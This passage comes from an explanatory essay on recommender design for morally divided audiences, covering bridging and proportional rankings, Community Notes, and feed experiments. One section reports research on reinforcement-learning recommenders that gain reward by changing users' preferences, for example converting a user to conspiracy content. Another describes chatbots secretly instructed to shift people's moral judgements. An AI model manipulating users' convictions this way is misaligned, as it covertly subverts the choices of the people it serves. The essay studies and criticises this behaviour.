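Proportional shares suit a page that people pick from much better than a playlist that everyone has to sit through. On the divided page, average approval per programme is 0.59 among secular users, 0.40 among religious users and 0.24 in the smallest group. Ten programmes like X would score higher with every group, at 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, so they would make a better playlist. But most people look for one thing to watch and skip the rest, so on a page the best programme for each group matters more than the average. That programme has an approval of 0.9 on the divided page, compared with 0.6 or less on the page of Xs.

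The order matters as well. A page that put the slaughterhouse film tenth would give the smallest group its share in a place few people reach. In *Proportional Rankings*, Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016) propose the stricter requirement that every top segment of the list, such as the first three items or the first ten, should represent groups in proportion to their size. A simple way to approximate this is to give each place to the group furthest behind its share. If ties go to the larger group, the page reads W, Y, W, W, Y, W, Z, W, Y, W. If they go to the smaller group, Z moves up from seventh place to fourth.

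*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies a weaker guarantee to comments, called justified representation. If a page has room for ten comments and there are 1,000 users, then in every group of at least 100 people who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of something on the page. Our smallest group just qualifies, but on a page with five places the minimum would be 200 people, and the group would lose its guarantee. If everyone in each group approves of that group's favourite comment, showing the three favourites would meet the requirement, and the other seven comments could be ones that nobody likes.

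### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Designers sometimes hear that mathematicians have proved fair group decisions impossible. The result they have in mind is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who published it in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce one ranking for the group. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

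- It accepts any rankings people might have and always produces a consistent order, so W never beats X while X beats Y and Y beats W.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Points systems break the condition about pairs. Suppose each user gives three points to their favourite programme, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last, and that everyone in a group ranks the programmes by that group's approval. W averages 2.1 points and X 2.0. The service then adds a talk show, V. Secular users rank it last, religious users put it between X and W, and opponents of animal farming put it between Y and W. With points now running from four to zero, X averages 3.0 and W 2.7. V finishes last, but adding it has moved X above W, even though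 no user changed their mind about either programme.

So a service that combines users' rankings has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. The theorem doesn't apply in the same way to approval shares, which contain information that rankings leave out. Average approval and the least-satisfied rule calculate a programme's score from that programme's own approvals, so adding V can't reverse the order of W and X as long as people's answers stay the same. But someone who approves of the better half of whatever is on offer may change her answer about X when a worse programme is added.

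Counting approvals also treats everyone's preferences as equally strong, but a religious user may mind the comedy far more than a secular user enjoys it. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that replacing rankings with numerical scores doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can compare the scores between people. A service that averages approvals makes that comparison implicitly.

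Even when people disagree, majority votes between pairs of programmes would never form a cycle if everyone could place the programmes on the same line from strict to permissive and preferred those closer to their own position. The theorem leaves the service to choose which condition to give up, but it doesn't show that all rules are equally bad. People with different convictions may reasonably choose to give up different conditions.

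### How Community Notes looks for agreement

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes on X. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta built its own version on X's published code. Community Notes uses its score to decide whether a note appears, not to rank a feed, but a video service could use the same kind of score to order comments.

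*Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, sets out a model that predicts how a rater *u* will rate a note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls it the "General Mood".
- i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's friendliness, since some people mark nearly everything as helpful.
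- i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for the other terms. This number decides whether X publishes the note.
- f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The model finds the positions that best fit the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close together. It penalizes large values of μ, i<sub>u</sub> and i<sub>n</sub> five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, a note that only one side likes gets a large f<sub>n</sub> and a small i<sub>n</sub>, while a note that both sides like gets the reverse.

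A note is published only if its i<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40, its f<sub>n</sub> is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. As a small example, suppose μ is 0.3, all raters have a friendliness of 0, and each rater is at either +0.7 or −0.7 on the line.

| Note | i<sub>n</sub> | f<sub>n</sub> | Predicted rating from raters at +0.7 | From raters at −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a jab at one party | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.92 | 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.42 = 0.08 |
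| Q, a link to the official figures | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.3 + 0.42 + 0.035 ≈ 0.76 | 0.3 + 0.42 − 0.035 ≈ 0.69 |

If nine of every ten raters are at +0.7, P gets an average rating of about 0.84 and Q about 0.75, so a ranking by average would put P above Q. Community Notes publishes Q but does not publish P.

A note's score also depends on how many ratings it has. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If a note's real ratings average 0.6 above what mood, friendliness and viewpoint would predict, its score after *k* ratings is 0.6 × k ÷ (k + 9), which reaches 0.40 at 18 ratings. A note that averages 0.5 above the prediction needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that averages 0.45 above needs 72.

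As a result, a helpful rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note with 20 ratings has a score of 0.402, and another rater marks it as helpful, with a surplus of 0.3. That surplus is favourable but smaller than 0.40, so it pulls the score down to 0.399, below the 0.40 line. A designer who used the formula for comments would have to explain to users why an extra vote in favour can make a comment disappear.

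### What Community Notes has achieved

According to Laprevotte, X published about 11% of the notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6% of its notes. Laprevotte cites one estimate that published notes on X appear on average 26 hours after the post, and other research that found roughly 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before its note becomes visible.

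The published notes seem to be good. Laprevotte cites studies in which notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The system's main fault is that it holds back so many other notes. Of the notes that had passed all the main model's other checks, a third were already rated highly enough and only needed more ratings. Many will never get them, because raters move on within a day or two.

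Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X published earlier, subject to some safeguards. The measures include support and opposition from each side. Replayed on past data, the rule added 35,945 notes. Among raters X chose at random, 85.8% of verdicts on the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published. If X added the rule to its present system, one established account trying to cheat could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. Any threshold for agreement involves a trade-off between missing good items and admitting bad ones.

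### Do these rankings make people less hostile?

Supporters of bridging hope for more than useful notes. They think that feeds which reward common ground might reduce affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other political party compared with one's own. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest test so far. They recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The study ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Each person got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives:

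- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also lowered insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative defending abortion rights.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
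- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Polarization is in standard deviations and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that would turn up less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | Polarization | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
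| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five rankings lowered polarization very slightly. A drop of 0.04 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Together, the rankings reduced the index by 0.027, a statistically significant change. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees out of an average of about 40, though this change alone narrowly missed statistical significance. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree change with about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States.

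Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to bridging as this section defines it, had the smallest effect on polarization. It was also the only one that clearly reduced time on X, by half a minute from an average of three minutes. The experiment supports lowering abuse and adding news more strongly than ranking by approval from both sides. It doesn't prove that bridging fails, because the differences between the rankings are small compared with their margins of error, and nobody had systematically checked the language model's guesses about what Republicans and Democrats would value.

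Stray and colleagues report that the rankings together cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit and raised it by 0.32 on X. These figures need some care, because they match the separate results for the two Uprank Bridging versions combined. The simple average of all five rankings is −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The changes are small either way, which matters for companies that assume a kinder feed would ruin their business. An index of users' experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or support for political violence.

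The sample limits what we can conclude. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. All used social media on a desktop computer at least some of the time, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. When they excluded everyone who had used X before the changes began, the effect on polarization fell to −0.015 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, though excluding only heavier users of X left it at −0.027. The study also changed feeds for only a few thousand scattered people. Authors might write differently if a platform changed everyone's ranking, and a browser extension can't test that.

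An earlier, shorter experiment moved hostile posts down the feed without trying to find common ground. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days to provide a baseline. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four of the features down the feed for some participants and showed extra posts of this kind to others.

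People who saw fewer such posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed when these posts were scarcer, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers detected no change in how often people shared or liked posts, or in the time they spent on X.

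Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that ranking affects how people feel about political opponents. They measured feelings towards parties, though, so they don't show whether feeds change moral beliefs. Someone can feel warmer towards vegans and still be just as sure that eating meat is fine.

### Can agreement bury a justified complaint?

Bridging rewards whatever the measured groups agree on, which may include a prejudice. Suppose the mountain rescue documentary contains a cruel joke about vegans, and approval among opponents of animal farming falls from 0.5 to 0. The documentary's bridging score stays at 0.6 because the service compares only secular and religious users. Under the least-satisfied rule, it would fall to last place.

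In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that shared prejudice against a minority could serve as the "bridge" between larger groups that disagree about everything else. A group of South Asian organisations had given the Board some evidence of majority bias in notes on X about India, where political divisions run along religion, caste, language and ethnicity at once. The Board wasn't sure how far that evidence generalised but found the risk plausible. The risk is greater if the minority has poor internet access, since fewer of its members will be able to rate notes.

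A ranking built on broad approval can hide a complaint even when users aren't prejudiced. The slaughterhouse film might document a crime, and most secular and religious users might still not want it on the front page. Critics can fairly say that such a ranking would have hidden most campaigns for reform in their early years, when few people outside them approved.

Defenders of bridging have a good answer to part of this objection. Ranking by average approval also puts the slaughterhouse film last, with 0.24, so the objection gives no reason to prefer that method. Bridging also determines only what everyone sees together, and the service can still recommend the film to people who might want it. But the vegan wants everyone else to see it too. Proportional shares meet that demand better than any change to the bridging formula, because they give him one place in ten whatever the other groups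 think. Evidence of a crime shouldn't depend on a ranking, and the service needs staff who will review it.

### Which disagreement does the system measure?

In the front-page example, the programme in second place depends on which groups the service compares, even though the approvals stay the same. When it compares secular and religious users, W comes second and Z ties for last. The two programmes swap places when it compares secular users with opponents of animal farming.

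A system that infers from ratings how people are divided may find a division that nobody intended it to use. A technical expert told the Oversight Board that contributors in some country might rate notes according to whether a post contains memes or praises a particular football star. The algorithm would then treat agreement between the player's fans and critics as bridging a divide, even if the country's dangerous conflict was about religion.

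X's own data suggest that one dimension isn't enough to describe how raters disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on two dimensions instead of one. The first dimension looked like left against right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. On ratings the model hadn't seen, adding the second dimension cut the error by 6%, while adding a third hardly helped. Raters' positions learned from eight other topics also predicted how they judged notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, so the second dimension doesn't just reflect what the notes are about.

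Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Left-wing and right-wing contributors who trust health agencies may accept a note, while people on both sides who distrust those agencies may reject it. The present model can't represent that division, so it records the note as less helpful.

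The obvious fix is to measure more divisions, which experts told the Board is technically possible. Designers would then have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divisions or only one. If it needed both, X would publish even fewer than one in nine notes. If either were enough, X would publish more, including some that one side of a serious dispute rejects. Andreou and Sirivianos leave this choice open and add that some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful. The Board advised Meta to be extremely cautious in countries where a single line can't describe the divisions that lead to violence. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta committed to considering the Board's criteria before it expands the programme beyond the United States.

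A video service with three known groups has an easier job because it can calculate the bridging score for every pair of groups and see which items change rank the most. If item Z moves from last to second when the service compares a different pair, someone should review Z before the service uses the score to rank it.

### Broad approval isn't truth

A false comment can win approval from users who otherwise disagree. If most users believe that fish feel no pain, both secular and religious users could approve a comment saying so. A true comment may also fail only because its subject is divisive. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X had published 27.2% of notes about scams, 9.0% of those about COVID-19 and vaccines, 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Differences in accuracy alone are very unlikely to explain why the rate for scams was four times the rate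 for immigration.

Agreement works rather well as a filter for factual notes. People who want to expose each other's mistakes have to accept the same note, and the study of vaccine notes suggests that few bad ones are published. Laprevotte also cites research in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers. Readers can therefore treat a published note as decent evidence, but they can infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

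That reply doesn't carry over to moral convictions, because nobody can check a moral judgement against official figures. A shared page has to lead with something, and bridging is better defended as a way to choose it than as a way to find the right answer. There is a case for choosing items that people can accept from different starting points, which is the idea behind public justification. The service should therefore check facts separately and avoid labels such as "trusted" or "verified" for items that have only won broad approval. An accurate label would be "Liked by people who often disagree".

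### A rule for each list

A service can use different rules in different places. A trending list is supposed to show what is popular, so it should rank by number of viewers, without bridging, or have a different name. The least-satisfied rule makes sense for a new user's first feed, because the service can't tell which group she belongs to, an offensive first screen may drive her away, and the rule matters only until she has made a few choices of her own. The service can use bridging to pick the top comments under a film about a divisive subject, as long as it reserves a few places for groups that would otherwise have none.

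The service can mix two rules on the front page. Suppose it gives five of the ten places to programmes like X and divides the other five, giving three to W, one to Y and one to Z. Average approval is 0.60 among secular users, 0.46 among religious users and 0.40 among opponents of animal farming. All three figures are higher than on the fully proportional page, and each group still finds at least one programme that 90% of its members approve of. Secular users lose three of their six comedies and religious users lose two of their three films, so some will object. The mix also requires five programmes like X. If the catalogue contains only one, the service will have to license more or go back to dividing most of the page.

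## Whether recommendations change people's convictions

A service that asks people about their convictions and ranks content by their answers treats those convictions as fixed. But a teenager who uses the same app every day for three years may come to see right and wrong differently, partly because of what it recommended. The company's surveys would then record opinions that its own rankings helped form.

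### How the loop works

A recommender learns from what people choose, and people mostly choose from what it shows them. Suppose a new user likes hunting and farming videos equally and finishes 40% of the videos she is shown of each kind. In her first week she happens to finish three about hunting and one about farming, so the system fills three-quarters of her feed with hunting. The next week it shows her 15 hunting videos and five farming ones, and she finishes six and two. She has again finished three hunting videos for every farming one, which looks like further evidence that she prefers hunting, although she still likes both equally.

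So far only her feed has changed. Her tastes may change too, since people often grow fond of what they know. After a year, she may no longer see anything wrong with killing deer for sport. A designer can't tell from the log which of these changes has happened.

Some recommender systems can also benefit from changing their users. Companies increasingly train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a long series of recommendations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a system has an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. The system might push people towards subjects with more content, or towards strong tastes, because people with strong tastes respond more.

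*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one he is shown scores −100. But seeing it makes him love them, so each one after that scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him gains the system nothing over two recommendations but 100 points over three. The system can therefore have an incentive to change what Bob wants even if nobody at the company intended it.

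Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait may get the most clicks today and make people distrust the service next month, and a system optimized only for the next click doesn't account for that distrust. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

### Estimating shifts before they happen

The 2022 paper proposes a way to predict such changes before a company releases a new recommender:

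1. Engineers collect records of what an existing system showed people and what they picked.
2. They train a model to infer each person's changing preferences from those records, using an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
3. They run simulated users through the new recommender and track where their preferences go.
4. They compare the result with a baseline, meaning a course of preferences that they consider safe.
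5. They train the recommender to do well by the baseline as well as by engagement.

Carroll and colleagues used two baselines: the preferences a person started with and the preferences she would develop if the system picked items at random. The penalized recommender scores each item by adding its values under her current preferences, her original preferences, and the preferences that random recommendations would have given her.

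Suppose that after a year of bullfights, another bullfight scores 3 by a user's present preferences, −2 by his original ones and −1 by the random baseline, for a total of 0. A cooking show scores 1.5 on all three, for a total of 4.5. A system that counts only present preferences picks the bullfight, while the penalized system, which uses the total, picks the cooking show.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users they had designed to be more rewarding once predictable. The table gives the average total score over a series of recommendations.

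| System | By present preferences | By original preferences | By the random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system earned the most engagement and made nearly everyone's preferences converge. The penalty largely prevented this convergence, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The researchers call that loss slight, though many companies wouldn't accept it. When the engineers didn't know how preferences change and had to estimate it, the penalized system still did much better.

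No real person took part, and "preference" here means only whatever explains the next choice, which need not be a conviction. The baselines also involve value judgements. Using original preferences as the baseline means treating any lasting change in a fourteen-year-old's outlook as damage, even if it came from learning something in a documentary. The random baseline depends on what is in the catalogue. If 80 of every 100 films are secular, the parent will not accept that a random feed shows how her son would have developed naturally. Ideally, the researchers would have used a person who knew about all the content and could take it all in, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

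### What feeds have done to real opinions

The best evidence that a platform's own feed can change political opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, American users of X were randomly assigned to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

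Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. While it was on, people had followed conservative activists it recommended, and they kept following them afterwards. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had switched the algorithm off and found no political effects, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such tests may come too late. Their positive result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed before the study and who may react differently from everyone else.

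By contrast, slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube changed which videos people watched but hardly changed their opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose others from recommendations that were either balanced or mostly on the same side as the last video. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design.

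In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't rule out effects of years of viewing, or effects on a few susceptible people. Many Americans have had an opinion about guns since childhood, while the X experiment measured opinions about events in the news that summer. A feed can probably shift opinions on new questions more easily than on old ones. Neither team measured a conviction such as whether eating meat is wrong. Six months of altered feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely changed how people felt about the other party.

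### Three posts and a change of mind

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024; republished 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether the ranking rule matters when people see only a few posts. First, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short arguments. Then 995 others gave their opinions on six topics on a scale from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments on each topic, and answered again. Half the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were forecasts that events would soon settle, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

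People saw posts picked in one of five ways: at random, by total votes up or down, by upvotes from their own political side, by an even balance of upvotes from both sides ("bridging"), or by a rule that favoured posts the other side liked and their own side had passed over ("intelligence-based"). The table shows how often a group under one rule beat a group under another; 50% means no difference.

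| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total votes | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Own side's upvotes | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Feeds picked by the reader's own side did worst on both agreement and accuracy, even though readers found those posts the most insightful. A company that judges its feed by asking people whether they learned something could therefore favor the feeds that do worst on both measures.

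Posts picked at random produced more agreement than posts picked by the bridging rule. This may be because the rule rewarded an even balance of upvotes rather than a large number of them, so a post that a few people on each side liked could come first. The intelligence-based rule did not beat a plain count of votes either. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the support for both rules as partial and the effects as highly dependent on the topic.

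The percentages also make the differences between rules look more certain than they are. The researchers drew 10,000 groups of 100 from only about 200 people per rule, so the same people appear in many groups. If one rule's 200 people happened to include a few more stubborn ones, that would affect nearly all of its groups.

### What users think other people believe

A feed can also mislead people about each other. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on the social network Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Each person got a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

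After the election, the engagement feed contained 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political content than the chronological one. Its users thought that people in their network disliked the other party more, by about 4.5 points on the survey's scale. They also misjudged what others thought of toxic posts, but accounts differ on how. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), they underestimated their network's tolerance of such posts, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting. A quotation from Brady in Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) implies that they overestimated it.

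Only 13.6% of participants engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A recommender that learns from engagement therefore gets most of its data about toxic posts from a small minority, but uses it to choose posts for everyone. The diversified feed reduced outrage and toxicity, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. According to Northwestern University, the feed also ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher, which is a decision about content from above, although Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no such decision.

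The researchers did not detect people's own views on political issues becoming more extreme in those eight weeks. A parent who comes to believe that secular people despise her may eventually harden against them, but the experiment doesn't show that happening.

### Chatbots that shift moral judgements

The most direct recent experiments on moral judgement concern AI chatbots, which, unlike a ranking, can argue with a person about a particular case. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed half of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and the other half with a neutral chatbot.

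When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. However, the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ones up, and extreme answers tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer twice. The neutral cases don't test this explanation well because they mixed high and low ratings, whose opposite movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. Their measure of the overall effect was 0.18 standard deviations immediately and 0.41 after two weeks, far below the figures of up to 2.07 in their abstract.

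A chatbot can briefly change how much weight people give to some values without trying to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults real dilemmas and asked them to write advice. Some first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help them think without recommending anything, while others read a fixed text by the same models. On Schwartz's questionnaire, those who had talked with a chatbot then gave 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight to personal values, especially power and achievement. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

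In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), the "AI" was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. It responded to moral dilemmas with answers that most people in the control group had rejected. Participants moved closer to those answers when the voice added a sentence or two of reasoning than when it gave only the answer, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. They may have found the reasons good, or they may only have been impressed that the voice gave any.

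We can learn little about recommenders from the size of these effects, because recommenders pick from other people's videos and can't answer a viewer's objection. A recommender may also influence someone for years, and nobody knows whether small daily shifts would add up or fade like those in the advice experiment. But the finding that people are bad at noticing such influence also applies to recommenders. Teng's participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, and in the advice experiment people's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose values had shifted. A video service therefore can't find out whether it has changed users' convictions by asking them.

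### Does ranking by a person's own values isolate her?

If the parent raises tradition in her settings, she will see less from people who think tradition is overrated. Critics call the result a filter bubble, a personalized feed that hides whatever a person might disagree with. The evidence that algorithms do this on a large scale is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) cites a 2015 study of Facebook in which the algorithm reduced people's exposure to opposing political content by 5–8% and their own choices reduced it by 15–20%. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) quotes a researcher who found that people would probably see less radical content than they usually do if they followed YouTube's recommendations at random.

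The feedback loop can also make users more alike. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop that kept retraining its recommender on customers' purchases. Each customer bought a wider variety of things, but overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. That concentration might harm a small religious publisher more than filter bubbles would.

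Value weights that the parent sets by hand are less risky than clicks in one respect, because watching more sermons doesn't raise them. If the service infers the weights from her viewing, the feedback loop returns. A feed ranked by caring can still include both sides of the abortion dispute, but nobody has followed users of such a feed for long enough to know whether they end up hearing less from opponents.

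### Should a service show people opposing convictions?

Mill gave the classic argument for showing people opinions they reject in *On Liberty*. Such an opinion may be true, or partly true, and even if it is false, people who never hear their own views challenged forget why they hold them. He thought they should hear the opposing view from someone who believes it. People with opposing convictions also have to live under the same laws, and they will find that easier if each side knows what the other thinks.

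The objection to showing people opposing views is that doing so harms some of them far more than others. A gay teenager has usually already heard that his feelings are sinful, and another sermon won't broaden his mind. A vegan may have eaten meat for 20 years before giving it up. Both could fairly ask why the service is designed as if they hadn't considered the other side.

Experiments on exposure to opposing views have had mixed results. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues reported that Republicans who followed an automated Twitter account of liberal messages for a month became more conservative. In 2021 Ro'ee Levy reported that people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side on Facebook became less hostile to that side, though their political opinions didn't change. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) reports that controlled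 experiments have found little evidence that seeing a view pushes people away from it. Exposure to opposing views may therefore harden people's convictions, but this doesn't seem typical, and it seems more likely to warm their feelings toward the other side than to change their opinions.

Material that conflicts with people's convictions can inform some of them, make others more certain of their views and offend others, so a service should measure these effects separately. It can avoid much of the offence by showing people the argument for a practice instead of the practice itself. For example, a parent can hear a doctor argue that frank sex education protects teenagers without watching an explicit episode, and a vegan can read a farmer's defence of his work without seeing a carcass. The service should label such items as opposing views and let people turn them off.

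Adding a few random items to each feed, as described in ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, is simpler, but it will rarely turn up the best opposing argument. The team also has to specify what should vary, because a list with ten topics and ten authors may still express a single moral outlook. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organization and a library, who meant quite different things by "diversity" even though all three organizations are public bodies.

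### Persuasion, unnoticed influence and manipulation

Suppose the vegan's brother gives up meat after a year on the video service. He may have watched a film that showed how farms work and argued that they are cruel, thought about it and agreed. In that case he was persuaded by reasons, because he could have examined the argument and rejected it. Or he may have seen so many plant-based recipes that meat began to seem old-fashioned, without thinking about why. Every ranking has some unnoticed influence of this second kind, whether or not anyone intended it.

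Manipulation is worse. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined it in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as influence that covertly subverts a person's power to decide. A service would manipulate the brother if it made up a figure for how many viewers had given up meat, or if it learned that he was easiest to sway when lonely and saved the farm films for those evenings. Other philosophers object that manipulation can be open, as when a mother makes her son feel guilty and both of them know she is doing it. In all these cases, the manipulator looks for whatever works and doesn't care whether it gives the person a good reason.

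Legitimate persuasion can involve strong emotion. A slaughterhouse film may horrify a user because what happens there is horrifying, and feeling that horror may be part of understanding it. A team can ask whether its method would work just as well for a false conclusion. Faking a film's popularity would, and so would recommending it on the evenings when the user is loneliest, but accurate footage is much harder to use in support of something false. The team can also ask whether it would be willing to tell the user what it was doing. Disclosure alone isn't enough, since Teng and colleagues cite research in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after a warning.

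If a company finds that its system profits from changes like Bob's and leaves it running, the company can no longer say that it didn't mean to manipulate people. This holds even if, as some people will say, an algorithm can't manipulate anyone because software has no intentions of its own.

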